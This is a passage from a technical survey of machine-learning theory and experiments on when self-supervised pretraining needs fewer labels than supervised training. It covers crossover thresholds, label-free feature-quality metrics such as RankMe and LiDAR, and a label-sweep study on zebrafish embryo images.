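$$\alpha > \alpha_0 = \frac{\kappa}{\sigma^2 (d_{base} - d_{eff})}.$$

(The limit describes the distribution of the error. Comparing averages takes a further technical condition that rules out rare, enormous errors, and Tinati and Tu assume it.)

If the amount of unlabelled data is fixed, every extra label lowers α. The two methods tie at n = m/α_0, which is the elementary crossover with b = κ/m, and supervised learning does better beyond that point. Doubling the unlabelled data doubles the number of labels at the crossover, but only if unlimited unlabelled data would give perfect features. If those features would still miss a part of f* with mean square b∞, the crossover cannot exceed σ²(d_base − d_eff)/b∞, however large m is.

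When d_eff equals d_base, pretraining gives no benefit at any ratio of unlabelled to labelled data, as in Du and Xiang's Gaussian example, where the features determined the whole input. Redundant features cause a different problem. If two features would be identical in the ideal representation, they differ slightly when m is finite, and least squares incurs the full σ²/n error for that tiny difference. Tinati and Tu's general theorem covers this case by replacing d_eff with a larger count that includes the directions pretraining errors introduce.

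Much of their proof is needed because many pretraining losses do not change when all the features are rotated together, so the estimated parameters do not converge to a single value. Rotating the features does not change the predictions of a least-squares probe either, so they analyse only the quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. They also simulated a mixture of four Gaussian clusters in 20 dimensions, with two unlabelled examples for each labelled one. As n grew, the error's distribution approached the predicted distribution.

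### A single hidden factor

The threshold has a simple form when one factor drives the inputs. Let x = ah + noise, where h is a standard Gaussian variable, the noise has variance 1 in each of d coordinates, and the vector a has squared length S. The label is y = ch + noise of variance v. Pretraining finds the leading principal component of the m unlabelled inputs, and the probe regresses y on that one feature.

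1. The best predictor of y is c(a·x)/(1 + S). It cannot determine h exactly, so the label noise around it is σ² = v + c²/(1 + S).
2. By the standard large-sample formula for eigenvectors, the squared sine of the angle between the leading component and a is about (d − 1)(1 + S)/(S²m).
3. The probe misses the squared length of the best predictor's coefficients, c²S/(1 + S)², times that squared sine. The approximation error is therefore
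$$b \approx \frac{c^2 (d-1)}{S(1+S)\,m}.$$
4. Here d_eff is 1 and d_base is d. Multiplying b by m and dividing by σ²(d − 1) gives
$$\alpha_0 = \frac{c^2}{S\,\big((1+S)v + c^2\big)}.$$

The dimension cancels, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of unlabelled to labelled examples, not on the dimension. With c = 1 and v = 0.5, the threshold for a strong factor with S = 4 is 1/14, or about 0.07, so pretraining does better as long as there are fewer than 14 labels for every unlabelled example. For a weak factor with S = 0.1, the threshold is about 6.5. It is at most 1/S, which it reaches when the label measures the factor without noise. Noisier labels lower the threshold because they hurt the supervised regression more than the one-feature probe.

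The formula applies only when m is well above d/S². Below that, the leading component in the spiked model carries no information about the factor. For S = 0.1 and d = 100, the ratio matters only with more than 10,000 unlabelled examples.

The table uses the strong factor with d = 100 and m = 1,000. The errors come from the rough formulas and are multiplied by 1,000.

| Labels n | m/n | Frozen feature | Supervised regression | PCA rerun on all inputs |
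|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 8.5 | 350 | 7.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 35 | 2.0 |
| 14,000 | 0.07 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

The last column recomputes the component after adding the labelled inputs to the unlabelled ones. The ratio of unlabelled to labelled inputs then can't fall below 1, so the crossover disappears whenever α_0 is below 1. For the strong factor, PCA on the labelled inputs alone would already beat ordinary regression, so much of the advantage over regression comes from knowing that one factor drives everything, and extra unlabelled data adds to it. For the weak factor, pooling the inputs is not enough to prevent a crossover.

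Tinati and Tu work out the same model for several factors, but their formula for the pretraining term (Corollary 6.4) implies a different threshold, Sc²/((1 + S)v + c²). That is about 1.1 for S = 4 and 0.06 for S = 0.1, so the factor that is harder to find would need fewer unlabelled examples. The mistake is in their appendix, which drops a term on the wrong grounds that it does not change the subspace the features span. An error in the estimated a tilts that subspace. Restoring the term divides the one-factor result by S² and gives the threshold given earlier. The formula of Njaradi and colleagues for one component in the spiked model gives the same approximation error as this corrected result. The mistake does not affect the general theorem.

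Ge and colleagues' fast rate also covers this model. With S = 4 and c = 1, their bound multiplies d/m by about 250,000, before an unspecified constant, while the true multiplier is 0.05. Taken literally, the bound would guarantee an advantage only with about 360,000 unlabelled examples per label, while the true threshold is 0.07. But the bound correctly includes a penalty for weak factors, which the formula in Corollary 6.4 lacks. As S shrinks, the exact error grows like 1/S and the bound like 1/S².

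The same paper's second linear example, for the spectral contrastive loss, gives a limit that depends on how strongly the kept directions correlate across the two views but omits the correlations of the discarded ones, which also matter. If a kept direction has correlation λ and a discarded one has a nearly equal correlation μ, it is hard to tell from a finite sample which to keep. For two directions and one feature, the discarded correlation scales the curvature of the loss around its minimum by (λ − μ)/λ, which multiplies the pretraining term by (λ/(λ − μ))². With correlations of 0.7 and 0.5, as for the time of day and the class in the dusk-and-noon photographs, that factor is about 12. So the ratio of unlabelled to labelled data that pretraining needs also depends on how clearly the pretext task separates the features worth keeping from the next best.

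### Much larger gaps in nonlinear models

In these linear examples, pretraining reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about d/r. Gradient descent on a nonlinear model can waste far more labels than that, which a good starting point avoids.

*Understanding the Benefits of SimCLR Pre-Training in Two-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Cao, 2024) analyses toy images made of two patches. One patch is the signal, a fixed vector μ times the label, which is +1 or −1. The other is Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of μ divided by the typical length of the noise patch. The network has one layer of filters and an activation that raises positive responses to a power q above 2.

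Earlier work on the same images showed that supervised training succeeds only if n is at least of order 1/SNR^q, up to logarithmic factors. During training, each filter can grow towards μ or towards the noise patches of individual images, and the power q amplifies any early lead. All n images contribute to growth towards μ, while only one contributes to growth towards each noise patch, but the noise patches are longer vectors. When n·SNR^q is too small, the filters mainly grow towards the noise patches. The network then fits its training images almost perfectly by memorising their noise, and the test loss stays large.

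Pretraining with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, needs on the order of 1/SNR² unlabelled images. Zhang and Cao show that its gradient steps behave like the power method, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix, and that this eigenvector points along μ. The filters therefore start fine-tuning aligned well enough with μ that a constant number of labels, again up to logarithmic factors, is enough.

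| | Labels | Unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 1/SNR^q | none |
| SimCLR, then fine-tuning | 1 | 1/SNR² |
| Supervised, with SNR = 0.1 and q = 3 | 1,000 | none |
| SimCLR, with SNR = 0.1 and q = 3 | 1 | 100 |

These are orders of magnitude with the constants left out.

Two assumptions make the example easier than practice. First, the altered copy of an image is a new image with the same label, so the two views are independent given the label, which is not true of real crops. Second, the theorem needs a very large dimension. With SNR = 0.1, q = 3 and ten labels, the condition requires about 10¹⁴ coordinates per patch, ignoring constants. Zhang and Cao describe most of their conditions, including this one, as non-essential, but their proof uses it.

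Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*, find a similar gap in a less extreme dimension. In a single-index model, the label depends on the input through one unknown direction, followed by a nonlinear function. They train a single-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, using each labelled example once. A random starting direction in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the right one, and for strongly nonlinear functions the gradient at that point is nearly all noise. In their setting, a random start needs at least on the order of d² labels, while starting from the leading principal component of unlabelled inputs needs just over order d. For d = 1,000, that is roughly a million labels compared with a thousand.

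The guarantee holds only if the direction in which the inputs vary most is correlated strongly enough with the direction that determines the label. Unlabelled inputs reveal only the direction of greatest variation. If the correlation is too weak, the network loses its small initial overlap with the label direction during training instead of building on it. A large unlabelled sample does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the direction of greatest variation.

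### Larger pretrained models

In the bounds so far, more unlabelled data shrinks one term of the error and leaves the other, which depends on n, alone. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, argue that this misses something practitioners see, which is that larger pretrained models also need fewer labels. They consider a pretrained model with a small trainable module, an adapter, inserted between its feature extractor and its output head. If some adapter in a given class would recover the best predictor closely enough, and the head is reasonably smooth, the error falls like

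$$n^{-2t/(2t+1)},$$

where t is larger for simpler classes of adapter. With t = 0.5 the error falls like n^(−0.5), and with t = 2 like n^(−0.8). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 then takes 10,000 labels in the first case and about 320 in the second. So if a better pretrained model leaves less for the adapter to do, the label requirement itself drops.

The theorem's key assumption is that the adapter can become simpler as pretraining data grows. Fukuchi and colleagues give no pretraining algorithm that guarantees this and call finding one an open question. Their experiments offer some support. On clipart pictures of household objects, an image network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million needed a deeper one. They found the same pattern when they connected image encoders of 86 and 303 million parameters to a small language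 model. But each experiment compares only two model sizes, and the theory is about the size of the pretraining sample, not the size of the model.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the remaining error

The floor of κ/m exists because the features stay frozen. In a linear model with more labels than input dimensions, fine-tuning the features to convergence without constraint removes the floor, but it also removes the advantage of pretraining at small n. The labelled squared error has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point, so the fine-tuned predictor is exactly the supervised one.

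A middle course does better than both. In the one-factor model, consider any of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the factor, where the true coefficient is zero. The pretrained predictor has a mean squared error of about σ²α_0/m in that direction, and supervised regression has σ²/n. The two errors are independent, so the best weighted average has an error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n + m/\alpha_0}.$$

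The m unlabelled examples count as m/α_0 extra labels, which is 14,000 for 1,000 unlabelled examples and S = 4. With 14,000 real labels, the frozen feature and supervised regression both have an error of 5.0 in the table, while the average has an error of 2.5. The average is never worse than either method. Ridge regression produces this average if it shrinks the coefficients towards the pretrained predictor instead of towards zero and uses the right penalty. That penalty depends on α_0, which is unknown in advance, so in practice it has to be chosen using held-out labels. Stopping the training early has a similar effect.

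The results for nonlinear models cover special cases. In the single-index model, Jones-McCormick and colleagues train all the weights after the PCA start. If that start is good enough, gradient descent on the labelled data removes the remaining error by recovering the label's direction instead of stopping at the principal component. Zhang and Cao also train all the filters of their network, which reaches a small test loss.

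Large models are more often fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a low-rank matrix added to them. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) derives the test error of a rank-one update in a simplified model of the attention layers used in language models. The update consistently gave a lower error than the frozen model, and simulations of the full pipeline agreed closely with the theory. However, a rank-one update can correct the pretrained weights in only one direction, so there is no general reason to expect it to eliminate the remaining error.

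Even where fine-tuning can correct the features, it may take a long time. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, study LoRA on single-index models, again with each labelled example used once. They prove that strong pretraining can prolong the initial search phase, in which training makes little progress, even when the pretraining and downstream tasks are well aligned. Each step uses a new labelled example, so a longer search also requires more labels. Tinati and Tu leave downstream models beyond linear regression to future work, and their threshold has no counterpart for this setting. For a network fine-tuned in the usual way, nobody has proved how many unlabelled examples per label it takes to beat training from scratch.

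## Estimating the conditions on a trained network

Nobody knows b, r or the threshold α₀ of a real network before pretraining, but a practitioner can measure the features afterwards. Unlabelled inputs are enough to find how many directions the features vary in, how much they vary along each, and how stable each direction is when the input is altered. These are most of the quantities that determine the estimation error.

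The approximation error b can't be estimated from the features alone, because it depends on the labels. Suppose the features are two independent numbers u and v, each symmetric around zero. If the label is the sign of u, a linear classifier on u makes no mistakes, but if the label is whether u and v have the same sign, the best linear probe predicts the average label every time. Any measurement of the features that doesn't use labels gives the same result in both cases.

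Without labels, the only detectable failure of the rank condition is that the features vary in too few directions. A linear probe's predictions cannot vary in more directions than its features do. If the input determines the label and the K classes are equally common, the label varies equally in K − 1 directions. Features that vary in only R < K − 1 directions therefore leave at least (K − 1 − R)/(K − 1) of the label's variance unexplained. With nine classes and five feature directions, at least 3/8 of the variance is unexplained.

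### Effective rank and RankMe

Counting the non-zero eigenvalues of a covariance matrix is not much use on real features, because rounding error and noise make nearly all of them non-zero. The effective rank is a smoother count. Divide each value in the spectrum by the total, so that the shares p_i sum to one, and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

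If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is k. Unlike the effective dimension of ridge regression, it does not depend on a penalty.

In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed using effective rank to choose training settings when no labels are available. They computed it from the singular values of the feature matrix, which for centred features are proportional to standard deviations instead of variances. The features came from the projector, a small network that sits on top of the encoder during pretraining and is usually discarded afterwards. Across 110 models, five pretraining methods and 11 datasets, choosing the setting with the highest effective rank lowered accuracy by less than half a point on average, compared with choosing it using ImageNet's validation labels.

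They also caution that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy, and that the measure should only be used to compare runs of the same method. They argue theoretically that the best possible training accuracy rises with the rank until the rank passes the number of classes. For squared error, this follows from the bound above. Accuracy can level off at a much lower rank, because a linear classifier that picks the class with the highest score can separate nine tight clusters arranged along one line.

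### Collapsed features and the low-rank condition

Practitioners treat features that vary in only a few directions as a failure, which they call dimensional collapse, while the theory requires few directions. The two views are compatible because features can have too few directions or too many. With fewer than K − 1 directions, each missing direction adds to b. Each direction beyond those that carry the label adds σ²/n to the probe's error, which matters only when n is small.

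RankMe's main tests used so many labels that extra directions add almost no error. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training labels, so even 2,048 directions add only 0.0016σ², whereas 50 redundant directions add 0.25σ² with 200 labels. Garrido and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on 1% or 10% of ImageNet's labels. With 1% of the labels, choosing SimCLR's temperature (a setting of its loss) by highest rank gave 30.9% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for the best temperature. With 10%, the gap was only 0.8 points. The larger gap at 1% fits the explanation that extra directions add more error when labels are scarce. However, choosing the temperature by linear-probe accuracy with all the labels did almost as badly at 1%, and fine-tuning changes the features.

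*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, by Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), gives a small example of rank and accuracy parting ways. Three runs on STL-10, a ten-class image set, differed only in the penalty that prevents collapse:

| Effective rank of projector output | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 87.5 | 55.0% |
| 109.8 | 55.1% |
| 248.4 | 51.1% |

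A fourth run, which used a different loss to match the two views, had a rank of 9.4 and an accuracy of 49.2%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that effective rank can diagnose collapse but does not measure quality. They attribute the drop in accuracy at a rank of 248.4 to a conflict between the penalty and the prediction task, so it is not clear evidence that redundancy itself reduces accuracy.

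### Rescaling one feature

Effective rank also depends on the scale of each feature. Two uncorrelated features of equal variance have an effective rank of 2. Multiply one of them by 0.1, and its variance falls to a hundredth of the other's. The shares become 0.99 and 0.01, and the effective rank falls to about 1.06. (With singular values, as in RankMe, the shares are 0.91 and 0.09 and the result is 1.36.)

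If one of two features is shrunk tenfold, least squares gives it a weight ten times larger and every prediction stays the same, but ridge predictions change. If both features started with variance 1 and λ is 0.1, ridge keeps 91% of each slope before the rescaling. Afterwards it still keeps 91% of the unchanged feature's slope, but only 9% of the shrunken one's. So effective rank matters somewhat for a ridge probe, and almost not at all for least squares with plenty of labels. Amplifying a direction of pure noise also raises the effective rank without improving predictions.

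Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, made this objection to RankMe and proposed a replacement:

1. Treat each unlabelled image as a class of its own, and make several altered copies of it.
2. Compute the covariance of the image averages, and the average covariance of the copies around their own image's average.
3. Divide the first matrix by the second, in the matrix sense, and take the effective rank of the resulting eigenvalues.

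Rescaling a feature changes both matrices in the same way, so the change cancels, apart from the effect of a small constant that LiDAR adds for numerical stability. In terms of the two-view operator, a direction whose correlation between copies is ρ has eigenvalue ρ/(1 − ρ). For the dusk-and-noon photographs, the eigenvalue is 2.3 for the time of day and 1 for the class. LiDAR therefore ignores directions that do not survive the alterations, but it counts redundant directions that do survive just as it counts the label.

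On I-JEPA, a method that predicts the features of hidden image regions, LiDAR tracked linear-probe accuracy more closely than RankMe when one training setting varied at a time. Kendall's τ with accuracy was 0.82 for LiDAR and 0.58 for RankMe. τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The model with the highest RankMe reached 56.8% on ImageNet, the one with the highest LiDAR reached 67.9%, and the best model reached 70.6%. When all the settings varied at random, LiDAR's advantage mostly vanished (0.84 against 0.83), and RankMe computed on altered copies of the images did best, at 0.90.

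### Comparisons across many models

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested seven such measures on 260 pretrained vision models, including 209 supervised and 32 self-supervised models. They fitted a linear classifier to each model's frozen features on six image datasets and computed rank correlations between each measure and test accuracy. They used the encoder's output because public repositories rarely include the projector.

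Across all models, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was weak, between 0.09 and 0.46. It was much stronger within a single network type. On CIFAR-100, the pooled correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.60, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90 within the four network types. The correlation was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of network type and dataset.

Some of the correlation between RankMe and accuracy probably comes from model size, since larger models of the same type tend to have more features and higher accuracy. Among RegNets, a family of convolutional networks, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.90, but dividing RankMe by the number of features changed it to −0.54.

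Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable measure overall. It estimates how many coordinates it takes to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the features lie, using the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Lower values went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.76. These correlations don't necessarily support the low-rank condition, because intrinsic dimension can be smaller than rank. For example, the features (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) trace out a closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1, but a linear probe has four slopes to estimate.

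Each measure failed in some settings. Intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation for ResNets on four of the six datasets, or for self-supervised models on satellite images. RankMe's correlation was significant for self-supervised models on only two datasets. A measure of how tightly the features cluster on a sphere correlated strongly for self-supervised models (−0.63 to −0.91 on five datasets) but did not work for supervised ones. The exponent of a power law fitted to the spectrum, which earlier researchers expected to be near 1 in good models, was generally not predictive. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value seemed predictive, but most of the correlation disappeared when Arputharaj and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a nearest-neighbour one.

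These measures do worse still on dense tasks, such as segmentation, where each patch of an image needs its own label. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed 16 pretraining methods through training and tested checkpoints on four segmentation datasets. Segmentation often got worse late in training while classification kept improving. Within a run, τ with segmentation quality averaged −0.08 for RankMe and −0.30 for LiDAR. Computing the two measures on patch features raised these averages to 0.24 and 0.33.

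Their own measure reached a correlation of 0.57. It groups patch features into clusters without labels, takes the distance from each patch to the nearest other cluster's centre, subtracts the typical radius of a cluster, and adds a multiple of the effective rank. The correlation was close to zero on three of the four datasets for DINO, a widely used method, and on one dataset for another method, Mugs. Choosing checkpoints with the measure instead of using the final one improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by 3.0 points on average. Over a third of that gain came from MoCo v3, whose final checkpoint was very poor, and the average gain for the other 15 methods was about 2 points.

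### Variance along the line between two classes

A few labels make it possible to measure the directions that matter to a particular task. For two classes, the relevant quantity is

$$\tilde V = \frac{\text{variance of one class along the line joining the two class averages}}{(\text{distance between the two class averages})^2}.$$

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) call this the directional class-distance-normalised variance (directional CDNV) in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*. The ordinary CDNV, V, uses the class's variance in all directions.

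The link to error is easiest to follow for a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average.

1. If the averages are known and lie a distance D apart, the classifier makes a mistake only when an input lies more than D/2 from its own average towards the other one. Movement at right angles to the line changes both distances equally.
2. The variance along the line is ṼD². By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of straying more than D/2 is at most ṼD² divided by D²/4, which is 4Ṽ.
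3. Only one side of the average counts, and the one-sided version of the inequality lowers this to 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ). No bound that uses only the variance can be lower, because a distribution on two points attains it.
4. In practice the averages come from n/K labels per class. Their errors point in every direction, so the total variance V comes back in, divided by the number of labels per class.

The 2025 bound has the form (K − 1)(14Ṽ + 28.5VK/n), with Ṽ and V averaged over pairs of classes. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, lowered the leading constant from 14 to 4, which is the best possible for a bound of this kind, and worked out the finite-sample terms in more detail. The table compares the two for two classes with Ṽ = 0.03 and V = 1. (The 2026 terms also need a fourth moment, calculated here for points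 that all lie at about the same distance from their class average.)

| Labels per class | 2025 bound on error | 2026 bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.85 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.42 | 0.12 |

An error bound above 0.5 is no better than random guessing for two classes, so neither bound is useful at 20 labels per class in this example. Even the 12% is pessimistic for well-behaved features. Gaussian classes with Ṽ = 0.03 and known averages, for example, would have an error of about 0.2%. Both bounds also add up the errors against every other class, so with nine classes the 12% becomes 96%.

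The experiments support the idea behind the bounds better than they support the bounds' numerical values. In the 2025 paper, contrastive training cut the directional CDNV about tenfold but the ordinary CDNV only modestly. In the 2026 paper, Luthra and colleagues trained four different methods on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs. Ṽ fell from 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.125, while the variance in other directions stayed large. These final values of Ṽ put the leading term alone between 12% and 50%. They also tested published encoders on pairs of classes, where the new bound dropped below 0.5 with a moderate number of labels and the older one did not.

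Like effective rank, Ṽ has the weakness of changing when a feature is rescaled. Transforming the features to be uncorrelated with unit variance removes this dependence. For two equally common and equally spread classes, 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ) then equals exactly 1 − B, where B is the captured posterior energy introduced with the rank condition.

The 2026 paper also helps explain why practitioners like high rank. Take two independent labels, such as an object's shape and colour. If Ṽ is small for both, the line joining the class averages for one label must be nearly perpendicular to the line for the other. With two classes per label, Ṽ = 0.03 and equal distances between averages, the cosine of the angle between the lines is at most 0.35. On synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the median cosine fell towards zero during training. Features that serve many unrelated labels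 therefore need roughly one direction for each, and for any one label the other directions are redundant. So high rank helps a general-purpose model used for many tasks, but hurts on a single task with few labels.

### Estimating a pretext task's value before training

All of these measures need a trained network. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, try to predict how useful a pretext task will be before the expensive pretraining run. A pretext task that matches altered copies assumes that the alteration leaves the label unchanged. They estimate three shares:

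- Learnability is the share of inputs on which a model can satisfy the assumption. They train a model briefly on a small unlabelled sample and count the inputs for which its outputs on two altered copies agree.
- Reliability is the share of those inputs for which the assumption is true. True labels are missing, so a second model, trained on the few labelled examples, supplies guesses.
- Completeness is the share of the remaining inputs on which the first model, classifying by the nearest class average, agrees with the second.

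The estimated accuracy is the product of the shares, so shares of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 give about 60%. Strictly, this is a lower bound, since a model can violate the assumption and still get the label right.

Jia and colleagues tested 115 pretext tasks, made from 11 image alterations at different strengths. On CIFAR-10 the estimate used five labelled and 50 unlabelled images per class, and its correlation with the accuracy after full self-supervised training was 0.82. Completeness alone gave 0.73, reliability alone 0.70 and learnability alone 0.22. Leaving out learnability lowered the correlation only from 0.82 to 0.81. They note that the final accuracies were mostly either high or low, so the correlation mostly reflects how well the estimate separates good alterations from bad ones, which is easier than picking the best of several good ones.

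Reliability stands in for the condition that copies rarely cross classes, and completeness roughly stands in for the rank condition. Their product does not measure redundancy, so it cannot predict how the value of a pretext task changes with the number of labels.

### Checking the rank condition with a small labelled set

A more direct check on a trained network is to estimate the share of a class's label variance that a linear probe could explain. With two equally common classes, this share is B.

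1. Compute the principal components of the frozen features on unlabelled inputs. Keep the top r, where r is at least K − 1 and well below n, and rescale each to mean zero and variance one. Choose r without looking at the labels.
2. For one class, average the rescaled features over its labelled examples and over all the other labelled examples. If D is the distance between the two averages and p is the class's frequency, the raw estimate of the share is p(1 − p)D².
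3. Correct for noise in the averages, which pushes them apart even when the features are useless. The corrected share is (n × raw estimate − r)/(n − 1). This is exact on average for two equally common classes and approximate otherwise.
4. Estimate the ceiling. Ask two people to label the same inputs independently, seeing only what the network sees. If their mistakes are unrelated, the correlation between their yes-or-no answers for the class estimates the largest share that any predictor could explain.
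5. Repeat with a larger r. If the corrected share rises by clearly more than its sampling error, part of the label lies along directions that the first choice dropped.

The gap between the ceiling and the corrected share, multiplied by p(1 − p), estimates the class's contribution to b. Step 4 is needed because the input itself may not determine the class.

For roughly Gaussian features and a true share R, the variance of the estimate is about 4R(1 − R)/n + 2r/n². With R = 0.5:

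| Labels n | Features kept r | Average raw estimate | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The third row shows why the correction matters. With 200 labels and 100 features, a network that captures half of the label's variance appears, on average, to capture all of it before the correction. The first row matches the smallest training set in the cell benchmark, which has only four labelled images per class. A corrected share of 0.5 there is compatible with a true share from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the formula is optimistic with so few labels.

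## Testing the comparison on real data by varying the number of labels

A label sweep directly tests whether pretraining helped by training models with and without it on 1%, 5%, 10% and so on of the labels, then comparing their results on held-out data. Measuring the features of a trained network may not be enough to tell, especially when only a few dozen labels are available for the measurement.

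Newell and Deng (2020) made an early systematic comparison in *How Useful Is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* They used synthetic images so that they could generate unlimited labels and control the difficulty. For each number of labels n, they found the number n̂ that a network trained from scratch needs to match a pretrained network given n labels, and they called n̂/n − 1 the utility of pretraining. If a network trained from scratch needs 600 labels to match a pretrained network given 200, the utility is 2. Utility was highest with few labels and usually fell to about zero before accuracy stopped improving. Linear-probe accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy after fine-tuning. Later studies with real images and expert labels have mostly found that the gain shrinks as labels are added, but the rate differs between studies.

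### What a fair comparison requires

1. Draw the labelled subsets first and nest them, so that the 5% subset contains the 1% subset. Otherwise a lucky draw at one size can look like an effect of label count. If many images come from one animal or patient, add them together, because 40 near-identical pictures are worth far fewer than 40 labels.
2. Give both networks the same architecture, the same inputs and the same augmentation (random alterations of the training images) when they train on labels. Otherwise the test measures those differences too, as in the yearbook experiment, where the supervised network saw only the border of each portrait.
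3. Tune both equally hard, at every label count, on a validation set that shrinks with the training set. A baseline tuned on all the labels may be badly set up for 1% of them, and a large validation set is a hidden supply of labels. Equal effort includes trying equally many models. If noise moves every score by about 5 points, the best of 24 equally good models beats the best of four by 4.6 points on average.
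4. Repeat everything with several random seeds, including the pretraining itself. Several fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network can't reveal that the network was a lucky one.
5. Compare in pairs, with the same subset and the same test images for both methods, and report an interval for the difference. Suppose accuracy varies by 5 points between subsets for both methods, with a correlation of 0.8. The difference then varies by 3.2 points if they share subsets and by 7.1 if they don't.
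6. Test both frozen and fine-tuned features. Frozen features can hit a floor that fine-tuning removes, so either test alone can give the wrong crossover.
7. Include a supervised baseline that starts from existing pretrained weights, usually ImageNet's. Without it, pretraining on one's own unlabelled data gets credit for a gain that a free download would have provided.
8. Use the test set only once, at the end. Picking the best training epoch by test accuracy makes every score too high, and it favours whichever method fluctuates more.

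None of the studies below follows all of these steps, and none measured the approximation error b, the rank of the redundancy or the threshold ratio of unlabelled to labelled data. The explanations offered for their results are therefore guesses that fit the theory.

### A gap that closes

Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, classified microscope images of embryos as normal, dead, unclear or showing one of seven malformations. Their training set has 135,484 images of only about 3,368 embryos, about 40 per embryo. They pretrained a ResNet50 on all the images with SwAV, a method that trains a network to assign two altered copies of an image to the same cluster. They then fine-tuned it on part of the labels and trained an identical network from random weights on the same part. They added labels one well of the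 culture plate at a time, which kept the images of each embryo together, and shrank the validation set in proportion.

| Embryos with labels | From scratch | Pretrained | Gap between means | Gap between best runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 (5%) | 45.7% | 70.2% | 24.5 | 20.7 |
| 337 (10%) | 61.5% | 77.4% | 15.9 | 11.3 |
| 674 (20%) | 72.2% | 81.7% | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| 1,684 (50%) | 84.6% | 88.0% | 3.4 | 0.8 |
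| 3,368 (100%) | 88.0% | 88.7% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The means are taken over five learning rates instead of five seeds, which exaggerates the gap between the two networks. With 10% of the labels, the scratch network's accuracy ranged from 46.5% at the lowest learning rate to 66.7% at the highest, while the pretrained network stayed between 76.7% and 78.0%. The last column compares the best runs, as anyone tuning both networks would, though choosing them by test accuracy overstates the accuracy of both. With 10% or more of the labels, the best scratch run always used the highest learning rate tried, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap further.

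By interpolation between the means, the scratch network needs about 590 embryos to match the pretrained one with 168 labels, which is a utility of 2.5 in Newell and Deng's terms. At 1,684 embryos the utility is 1.0, since the scratch network needs all 3,368 to reach 88.0%. So pretraining still reduced the number of labels needed here when accuracy had nearly levelled off.

Whether the frozen features match supervised learning depends on the supervised model used for comparison. With all the labels, a small nonlinear classifier on these features reached 87.1%, the same as EmbryoNet, a published supervised network trained on embryos of many ages. But a ResNet50 trained from scratch on embryos of the right age reached 89.9% in the same study, and a different architecture with stronger augmentation reached 92.6%.

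The shrinking gap is what the formulas predict if pretraining mainly saves estimation error. But the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images also fell from 20 to 1 as labels were added, because the unlabelled set stayed the same. Either effect could produce the curve, and fine-tuning may have removed any error floor the frozen features had. There is also a hint of redundancy, because the features grouped the images mainly by which of two microscopes had taken them, and the malformations separated only within each group. All altered copies of an image share the same microscope, just as they share the time of day in the dusk-and-noon photographs. The microscope did not displace the label here, perhaps because the network had more features than it needed.

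### Estimating the crossover and its uncertainty

The network pretrained on embryo images never clearly falls behind the network trained from scratch, so there is no crossover to estimate. Lautenschlager and colleagues also fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet with SwAV, which does fall behind. The differences below are in percentage points, between runs with the same learning rate.

| Labels | Mean difference | Range over five learning rates |
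|---|---|---|
| 5% | +13.2 | +4.9 to +22.7 |
| 10% | +10.1 | +7.0 to +19.3 |
| 20% | +5.5 | +2.8 to +10.6 |
| 50% | −2.4 | −3.8 to −0.6 |
| 100% | −2.9 | −4.9 to −0.2 |

1. Find where the mean difference changes sign. Here that is between 20% and 50%, and all five learning rates agree.
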